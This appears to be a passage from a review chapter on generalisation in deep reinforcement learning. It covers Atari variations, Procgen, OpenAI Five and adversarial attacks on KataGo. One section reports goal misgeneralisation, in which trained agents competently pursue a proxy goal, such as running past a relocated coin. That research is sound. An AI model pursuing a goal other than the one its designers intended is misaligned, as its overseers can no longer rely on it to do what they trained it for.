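Most of the human participants were poor players with a lot of room to improve, while most of the agents had nearly mastered their games. In Pong, DQN's score after the change was about the same as people's score before it. The order of play may also have helped people, since everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice. No comparison group kept playing the original.

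The experiment also tested agents only on zero-shot generalisation, because their networks stayed fixed, while people could keep learning for 15 minutes. A sample instruction screen for Freeway even told players that all the cars had stopped. Part of people's advantage therefore came from adaptation. The experiment cannot show how quickly an agent would recover if it continued training on the variation.

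People also seem to memorise sometimes. In Ms. Pac-Man, their margin over random play fell by 37% in the new maze, compared with 90% for DQN. Blüml and colleagues think tiredness may explain part of the drop, because the game is stressful, but they also suggest that players had learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze.

Defenders of deep RL can also point out that the agents had no opportunity to learn which features of a game might change. In every game of Pong an agent had played, the opponent followed the ball, so watching the opponent earned the same reward as watching the ball, and nothing in the training data favoured watching the ball. People prefer to watch the ball because they know about balls and opponents from elsewhere. An agent would need either some of that knowledge or training in which the opponent's position is sometimes a misleading guide to the ball's. Korkmaz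 observes that many of the changes researchers make during training to improve generalisation can also serve as tests of it. HackAtari's variations could be used in both ways, but they would no longer test how an agent handles unfamiliar changes if it had trained on them. Other researchers have trained agents on large numbers of varied levels.

The defence explains why the agents fail, but an agent that reasonably learned to depend on an accidental feature of its training will still fail when that feature changes. However, the paper's title claims more than the experiment can support, although a footnote narrows the claim by defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks of this kind.

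### Giving the agent objects

If agents fail because they rely too heavily on the exact appearance of the screen, one remedy is to give them the objects' positions. OCCAM hides the background and shows the network only the objects, in some versions as plain shapes without colour or detail. SCoBots goes further and turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties. In the version Blüml and colleagues tested, decision trees then choose the action through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A person can read such a policy, unlike the weights of a neural network. Both methods use PPO for training, so the researchers could compare them with ordinary PPO.

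Representing the screen as objects protects an agent well against colour changes. When River Raid's colours changed, ordinary PPO's score dropped from 16,186 to 368, while OCCAM with plain shapes went from 7,958 to 7,850. In Boxing, where the player's boxer turned red, PPO fell from 99 to −1 and OCCAM stayed at 96. OCCAM scored lower than PPO in the original River Raid, perhaps because it had trained for only 40 million frames.

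Some of this protection comes from how the agents get their information. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier tools for listing the objects in Atari games read them from the console's memory, so a change of colour need not affect the list. New colours did disrupt AXIOM, which finds the objects in the pixels itself.

Changes to the rules are harder for these agents. OCCAM with plain shapes scored zero in Freeway with the cars stopped and zero in Kangaroo without the monkeys, after averaging 33 and 8,425 on the originals. It coped fairly well with the motionless opponent in Pong, where its score fell from 19 to 12. SCoBots was the most robust overall. Its scores dropped by about 20% across the games, and it lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Still, Blüml and colleagues found large drops for all the object-based agents on most changes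 to the rules.

An agent that is given the objects' positions still has to learn which objects matter. In Pong, the opponent's position is as good a clue in a list of objects as it is in an image, and the SCoBots paper found that agents with readable policies learn the same shortcut. A person has a better chance of noticing the problem, though, when the policy is readable.

### Rebuilding the games

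HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in its memory. It can stop the monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo, for example, but it cannot move the ladders. Delfosse and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HackAtari, have therefore rewritten more than 45 Atari games from scratch as JAXtari. Researchers can edit the rules of these versions directly, for example to move the ladders, replace the coconuts with fireballs or take points away for punching.

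Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games, for 10 million environment steps each, and then tested it on altered versions without further training. Its scores fell on most of the changes. On several games, the agent failed when only the appearance of the objects changed. These results extend the earlier findings to many more kinds of change, but for only one algorithm and with a fifth of the training that the HackAtari agents had. The researchers also ran no human study, so they relied on their own judgement of whether a given change makes a game easier. They warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, and recommend reporting these separately from changes of appearance.

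The remakes differ slightly from the originals in timing and collisions. Agents learn both at a similar rate and discover some of the same shortcuts, but Delfosse and colleagues write that these small differences prevent an agent trained on one version from playing the other directly. They give this as a reason for not attempting an exact copy, but it also illustrates that small changes to a game can make a trained agent fail.

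Work on remedies continued in 2026. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, by some of the same researchers, studies a compromise in which the network receives both pixels and information about objects. Delfosse and colleagues count this approach among the methods that address robustness in general but do not isolate which assumptions an agent has learned. A system called Kintsugi stores its policy as an editable set of rules and can repair those that turn out to be brittle.

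JAXtari's speed may matter more than the range of changes it offers. It runs thousands of copies of a game on one graphics processor, and PPO trained from pixels for 100 million steps in an average of 32 minutes. At that speed, an agent can train on a game whose colours, rules and layout keep changing, much as Irpan suggested in 2018. Delfosse and colleagues propose this as a remedy for shortcuts, but they trained their own agents only on the unmodified games.

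## CoinRun and Procgen: testing on levels never seen in training

Training on many different levels removes some of the coincidences that agents exploit, such as the Pong opponent that always follows the ball. Researchers can also hold back other levels for testing. Hand-designed games rarely have enough levels for this, so researchers write programs that generate them. The program starts from a number called the seed, which determines the layout, enemies and background, so the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers might train an agent on levels from 500 seeds and then test it on levels from other seeds.

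Kirk and colleagues describe such a game as a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task's states, actions, rewards and rules. The context, c, is whatever stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes. In a generated game it is the seed. In medicine it could be the patient, who determines how well each treatment works. If R(π, c) is the average return of policy π in context c, the generalisation gap is

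G(π) = average of R(π, c) over training contexts − average of R(π, c) over test contexts

An agent that solves 98% of its training levels and 71% of the held-out ones has a gap of 27 percentage points.

The same generator usually produces both the training and test levels, so the test contains no new kinds of object or rules. This is a much milder test than HackAtari's changes to the Atari games. Kirk and colleagues also point out that, when experimenters control levels only through seeds, two levels can differ in layout, colours and enemies all at once, so an experimenter cannot tell which difference made the agent fail. They recommend generators that also let experimenters change one feature at a time.

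### Memorising mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent can memorise. They used A3C to train agents to collect some objects and avoid others in small mazes, where the best possible score was 2.1. In one version, they randomly chose which objects were good and which were bad in each training maze, and kept that choice fixed whenever the maze reappeared. An agent could therefore score well in training only by memorising individual mazes.

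The table gives the average scores of the three best agents on the simplest mazes.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Every agent got a perfect training score with normal rewards, whether it had learned something general or almost nothing. When the rewards were random, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes nearly perfectly.

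Atari researchers had hoped to catch memorisation with sticky actions and varied starting positions. Zhang and colleagues found that agents which had memorised their mazes still scored well on them with either or both of these methods, and that only tests on new mazes revealed the problem. After an unintended step, an agent can carry on from the neighbouring square because its network responds to the current observation.

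The type of network also affected scores in new mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, a convolutional network scored 2.0 in new ones. A fully connected network, which has no built-in tendency to treat similar patches of the image alike, scored 1.6, although both had performed perfectly in training. Zhang and colleagues add that people overfit too. For example, a cyclist can take months to relearn how to ride when the handlebars turn the wheel in the opposite direction.

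### How many levels agents need

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. They trained PPO for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, comparing DQN's small image network with the 15-layer one from the IMPALA agent. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved.

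| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | Larger network: training | Larger network: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent with 500 training levels made at least 500 attempts at each, since an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps. With the small network, it still failed on 29% of new levels. More practice on the same levels is therefore a poor substitute for more levels. The small network's gap between training and test scores almost closes at 16,000 levels, partly because its training score fell by ten points. The larger network's gap is within two points at 4,000 levels, with no such drop in its training score.

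Other games needed more training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it and had to remember the rest, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. With 64,000 training mazes, the gap fell below one percentage point.

Cobbe and colleagues then tried to improve generalisation in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, using standard methods from supervised learning. These included penalising large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), rescaling the signals between layers (batch normalisation) and covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. All of them helped, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining three was only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped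 more than any of them.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the *training* score, which rarely happens in supervised learning. The researchers attribute this to easy levels teaching skills that help with hard ones. Networks with two or four times as many channels per layer learned faster and generalised better, while DQN's small network hardly learned at all.

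One of their experiments imitated how agents train on Atari. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only after finishing one. It became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found it had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. Rising scores on a fixed game can therefore give a false impression of skill.

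Procgen became a standard test and the subject of a 2020 competition, which *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes. Researchers now usually train on 200 levels of the easy version for 25 million steps, or on 500 levels of the hard version for 200 million. Both sides of the debate can cite these results, because agents learn general skills if their training is varied enough, but they need thousands of levels of one simple game to do it.

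### Why training on levels leaves the agent uncertain

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that generalisation poses a problem in reinforcement learning that it does not pose in supervised learning. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot can read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better, but nothing in training would have taught it that.

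The map contains all the necessary information, so the task counts as fully observed. But many ways of reading maps fit all the training examples and disagree about a new one. In effect, the robot is in one of several possible environments and cannot tell which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent cannot see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. They prove that if the agent starts with accurate beliefs about which environments are likely, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best policy for new levels.

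They demonstrate the problem with a guessing game in which the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer and guesses again, up to 20 times, while a right answer ends the episode. Suppose the agent correctly estimates a 90% chance that a new picture shows a shirt and a 10% chance that it shows a coat.

- If it always answers "shirt", it makes 20 mistakes on one such picture in ten, or 2 per picture on average.
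- If it answers "shirt" and then switches to "coat" when that is wrong, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average.
- If it cannot remember its earlier answers, it should answer at random, but with carefully chosen probabilities.

An agent that gives the right answer y with probability π(y) each time needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. If p(y) is the probability that y is right, the expected number of mistakes is therefore

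Σ p(y) × (1/π(y) − 1)

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Since √0.9 is three times √0.1, the agent should answer "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%. It then makes 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 mistakes on average. If it answered "shirt" 90% of the time, to match its confidence, or tossed a coin, it would average 1 mistake.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures, it learned to keep giving the same answer to a picture even when that answer was wrong. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or ruled out answers they had already tried, did equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones. Giving DQN a memory would not be enough to fix this, because once it knows all the training pictures, it makes no mistakes on them and cannot learn what to do after one.

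The best action under uncertainty may even be one that is wrong in every possible environment. Suppose one lever gives 1 point per pull and another takes away 2, and the agent does not know which is which. Pulling either one loses half a point on average, so an agent without memory should leave both alone, even though an agent that knew which was which would always pull the good one. An agent with memory should pull one lever once to find out which is good, then keep pulling the good one. An agent trained with the levers in fixed positions would not learn to avoid them or to test them.

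This limits what ordinary regularisation can do. Penalising large weights or altering the images may help a network guess right more often, but it does not teach the agent what to do after a wrong guess. Adding randomness gives the agent a crude way to recover, which may be why it worked so well in CoinRun. The right amount of randomness depends on how sure the agent is. If "shirt" and "coat" are equally likely, it should choose each half of the time, and if it is 99.99% confident in "shirt", it should choose "shirt" 99% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods, which ignore the agent's uncertainty, can perform arbitrarily badly.

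### Exploring when unsure

The same team's remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If one policy gives left a 90% probability and another gives right 90%, the combined policy chooses evenly between them. If all four give right the highest probability, so does the combined policy. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one, which discourages it from exploiting quirks of its own levels.

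LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's test score fell below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so LEEP's gain did not come only from having several networks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent everything an agent might be uncertain about.

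Zisselman and colleagues took the idea further in 2023 by training one policy purely to explore and several others to collect reward. In a new level, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when they agree and otherwise explores. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist, two games in which most methods generalise badly.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows how much randomness in choosing actions at test time can matter. Keshari trained PPO on eight Procgen games and tested each agent both when it chose actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and when it always took the most probable action. Keshari also measured random play on the same levels. The table gives scores on new levels in four of the games.

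| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 |

In Miner, the same network is five times as good as random play when it samples its actions, but worse than random play when it always takes the most probable one. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness can repeat a failing move indefinitely, like the guesser that keeps answering "shirt". This is plausible but unproven, and in Fruitbot sampling makes the agent worse. The agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, so their policies may have spread probability across actions more evenly than usual.

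The scores for random play also make the generalisation gap easier to interpret. On Heist, training for 25 million steps raised the score on training levels to 6.9, against 3.5 for random play, but did not change the score on new levels. Keshari checked the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that tested on new levels sampled actions from the policy, at least for agents trained with policy gradients, so their results are consistent with one another in this respect. Nine did so without an explicit setting.

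### Better networks and better choices of level

Other remedies aim to make the network's first guess right more often. One is image augmentation, which is awkward to combine with policy gradients because the update assumes that the agent chose its action after seeing the original screen. Showing the network an altered screen during the update makes the calculation wrong. UCB-DrAC, which Raileanu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the usual update and adds two terms that penalise the network if its action probabilities or value estimate change when the image is altered. It also learns which type of alteration works best in each game.

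In the same year, Raileanu and Fergus proposed using separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. PPO needs both, and they often share most of a network. The value of a position depends on how much of the level is left, and levels that look alike at the start can differ greatly in length. To predict the value accurately, the network therefore has to recognise individual levels, perhaps by their backgrounds. The right action usually depends only on what is nearby, so a separate policy network is less likely to pick up details that identify a level.

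Prioritized Level Replay, by Jiang and colleagues, changes which levels the agent practises. After each attempt, it scores the level by how wrong the agent's value estimates were, and it returns more often to levels with large errors. Errors are small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels so hard that it correctly expects no reward, so the agent spends most of its time on levels it can learn from. The method alone matched UCB-DrAC on Procgen. The two combined scored 76% higher than PPO on new levels, with no additional training levels.

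Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly made further improvements of these kinds. *Impoola* (2025) changes one step in the IMPALA network so that it averages each feature over the whole screen instead of keeping a separate value for every position. This makes the network less sensitive to exactly where things are, and it generalised better on Procgen than larger and more complicated networks. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), the policy learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the scene, which also improved scores on new levels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) introduces a penalty on complicated policies, which raised the final score in three of the four games tested and sped up learning in the fourth.

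*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) combines level selection with a world model. The agent learns the model from a fixed set of recorded play, then practises in it on imagined levels chosen for their difficulty. On all seven games tested, it beat other methods that learn from recordings. The comparison methods were weak in places, though. Plain imitation of the recordings averaged 2.1 on Heist, below the 3.2 that Keshari measured for random play, if the two set-ups are comparable.

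These results do not show which method is best, because the experiments used different games, difficulty settings and training data. Differences in implementation can also affect scores as much as the improvements in method do. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new implementation of PPG, a variant of PPO with separate networks, scored about 10% higher on new levels than the original implementation. The paper's version of DCPG, another method, scored lower than the published DCPG results.

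### The moved coin

A small generalisation gap does not show that an agent has learned the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels, more than were needed to close the gap in the original experiments. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward.

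Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because the agent can pursue the wrong goal effectively, rather than only cause accidents through incompetence.

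Average return does not separate the two kinds of failure. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that always aimed for the coin but died in 41% of levels would have the same average return, but would need quite different further training. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often their agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

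PPO's value network had learned yet another goal. It gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the position the value network rated highest.

The mistake also occurred in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained on levels with too few keys to open every chest. When given twice as many keys as it needed, it collected all of them before opening the last chest.

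Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether the goal was yellow things or lines, so it is hard to call that choice wrong. The same argument is the best defence of the CoinRun agent, but it does not help a designer who wanted the agent to get the coin.

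### Levels that reveal the wrong goal

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. The incentive was surprisingly small, because if running to the end misses the coin in about 41% of such levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses less than 1% of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level were enough to make the agent look for coins everywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

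In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare levels may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns at least 99% of the possible reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible score can end with this policy. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, and the 2% experiment shows that agents sometimes learn the right goal from a small incentive.

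Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. For an agent that ignores the cheese, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A program that selects for high regret will keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to it. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, because the program could keep choosing impossible levels, which have zero regret because no agent could do better.

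Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent which nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise badly on any mix of levels from the generator. In practice, the training program can only estimate regret, because it does not know the best possible return. In experiments on small generated mazes and similar games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Choosing training levels by estimated regret was more reliable, particularly with newer versions of the method, but sometimes failed too.

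The method also works only if the generator can produce the revealing levels and the reward is correct in them. The original CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the far right, so no selection of its levels could have taught the agent to look for the coin.

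## Dota 2 and Go: huge amounts of self-play, and unfamiliar opponents

Generated levels vary an agent's surroundings, but in a competitive game the opponent varies too, and the agent can train by playing against itself. Such games are also the strongest case for ignoring data efficiency, because computers can run thousands of them at once, and Irpan conceded that the amount of experience hardly matters when it is easy to generate.

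### Learning from copies of itself

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. A copy is about as strong as the agent, so the agent wins about half its games and can learn from each result. A beginner training against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the difficulty rises at a pace the agent can follow.

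DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way, without human examples. Like EfficientZero, it searches possible continuations before each move and trains its network to suggest the moves that came out best in the search. The network also learns to predict who will win, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*.

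Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving the agent overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock trains its copy to play paper, which leads to scissors and then back to rock, even though each version beats the last. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in such games is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical versions may not converge. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of many agents, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others.

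### 45,000 years of Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five, an agent that makes about 20,000 decisions per game. Copies of one network control the team's five characters, or heroes. The network played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest, which makes circling between strategies less likely. OpenAI also added rewards for things such as collecting resources, and found these important for successful training.

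According to OpenAI (2019), the agent had played about 45,000 years of game time by April 2019. At 45 minutes each, that is around half a billion games. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would play about four years of game time, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Berner and colleagues estimated that they trained their agent for 25 times as long as DeepMind trained AlphaGo, with a network 20 times larger, and that AlphaStar had matched or slightly exceeded their scale.

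The team had so much fresh experience that it had little reason to reuse any. In tests of early training, using each observation two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. By contrast, agents such as BBF, which get only two hours of Atari play, depend on heavy reuse.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. The agent received the state of the game as numbers, so it did not have to interpret the screen.

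OpenAI Five lost to professionals at a 2018 tournament, after about 10,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether anyone could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, but it also won 99% of the others. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. But 3,193 teams took part, so on average each had only two or three games in which to look for a weakness.

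### Keeping up with a changing game

Dota 2's publisher regularly changes the rules, and OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network. Training from scratch each time would have cost too much, so they developed a procedure they called surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new inputs, actions or size but at first behaves the same or nearly the same. For example, if the engineers add an input, they can give it a weight of zero, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged until further training adjusts the weight. They did this more than 20 times in ten months, and moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG.

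This adaptation came from more training, not zero-shot generalisation, and it had limits. OpenAI dropped a hero called Lich because one update had changed it so much. When OpenAI expanded the pool to 25 heroes, several weeks of training brought the agent's play with the larger pool to about the 95th percentile of players, below professional level. Berner and colleagues also trained a new network on only the final version of the game. It used a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, so the repeatedly altered network had stalled below the level a fresh one could reach.

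Although OpenAI Five had trained only in teams of its own copies, it generalised to playing alongside people without further training, which surprised its makers.

### Experience has become cheaper

OpenAI, like Irpan, saw the need for so much experience as a limitation outside games and simulations. In games, the computing time needed to generate it has fallen sharply since 2019. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play an online strategy game in which players fight for territory on a partly hidden map. Their simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor when the moves are random. At that rate, it produces about eight months of normal-speed play every second, though training is slower because a network has to choose the moves.

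After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. Self-play alone did not solve the problem of sparse reward, because beginners rarely find each other's base by chance, so the researchers placed the bases close together at first and moved them apart as the agent improved.

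A research effort that cost millions of dollars had failed to master Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The researchers spread the match over three weeks and told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, which gave him a chance to find and exploit its weaknesses.

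### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

An agent that beats the best human players may still fail against an unfamiliar kind of opponent. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

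The researchers trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. A new attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early, weaker versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then versions that searched further ahead.

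The first successful attack won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and trained another attacker.

The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

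KataGo's strength depends on how many visits its search makes, which is roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate it is much stronger than any person, it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not a good Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

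Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people later used the method against several other leading Go programs.

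### Why so much practice did not help

The rules and the board were the same as in training, so the distribution shift came entirely from the opponent. In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, neither side will spend dozens of moves surrounding one, so playing more games against itself doesn't produce the result that would correct the mistake. The same happens to a world-model agent that wrongly predicts that an action is useless and so never tries it.

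KataGo's predictions provide some evidence for this explanation. In the games it lost to the attacker, it predicted the result much less accurately for most of the game than it did in self-play. Exposure to rings also helped KataGo resist the attack. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits.

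The fix did not work against variations on the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

### Three defences and their limits

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against these attacks. One was Wu's training on ring positions, which had continued with more examples. Another was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often new attackers beat the defended programs.

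| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after one year of training on rings | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of training on rings | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The defences therefore only partly worked. Training on rings stopped the original attack completely, and the nine-round version usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But new attackers won with differently shaped rings, and they needed far less computation than the programs they beat. To a human player, these rings differ only slightly and are no harder to deal with. Another attacker found a different weakness in the version trained on rings for a year. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repetition then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This worked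 in 91% of games at 512 visits but less well when KataGo searched more.

The nine-round defence made attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The original attacker, which had not trained against this program, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games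 at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and named self-play as a likely one, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In games that started from 24 positions already containing rings, the original attacker won 24% against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. So the design of the network matters, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the test the other defences failed. Their result also makes it harder to blame self-play, because both networks were trained on a million human games and the convolutional one still evaluated the rings wrongly. Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so the lack of such positions in the training data may matter more than self-play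 itself.

Training against a wider range of opponents might supply such positions. *Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments with a two-player game in which policies trained in leagues, or by a related method that keeps adding agents to a population, were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by single-player PPO. A newly trained exploiter still learned to beat each of these policies more than half the time.

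### People have weaknesses too

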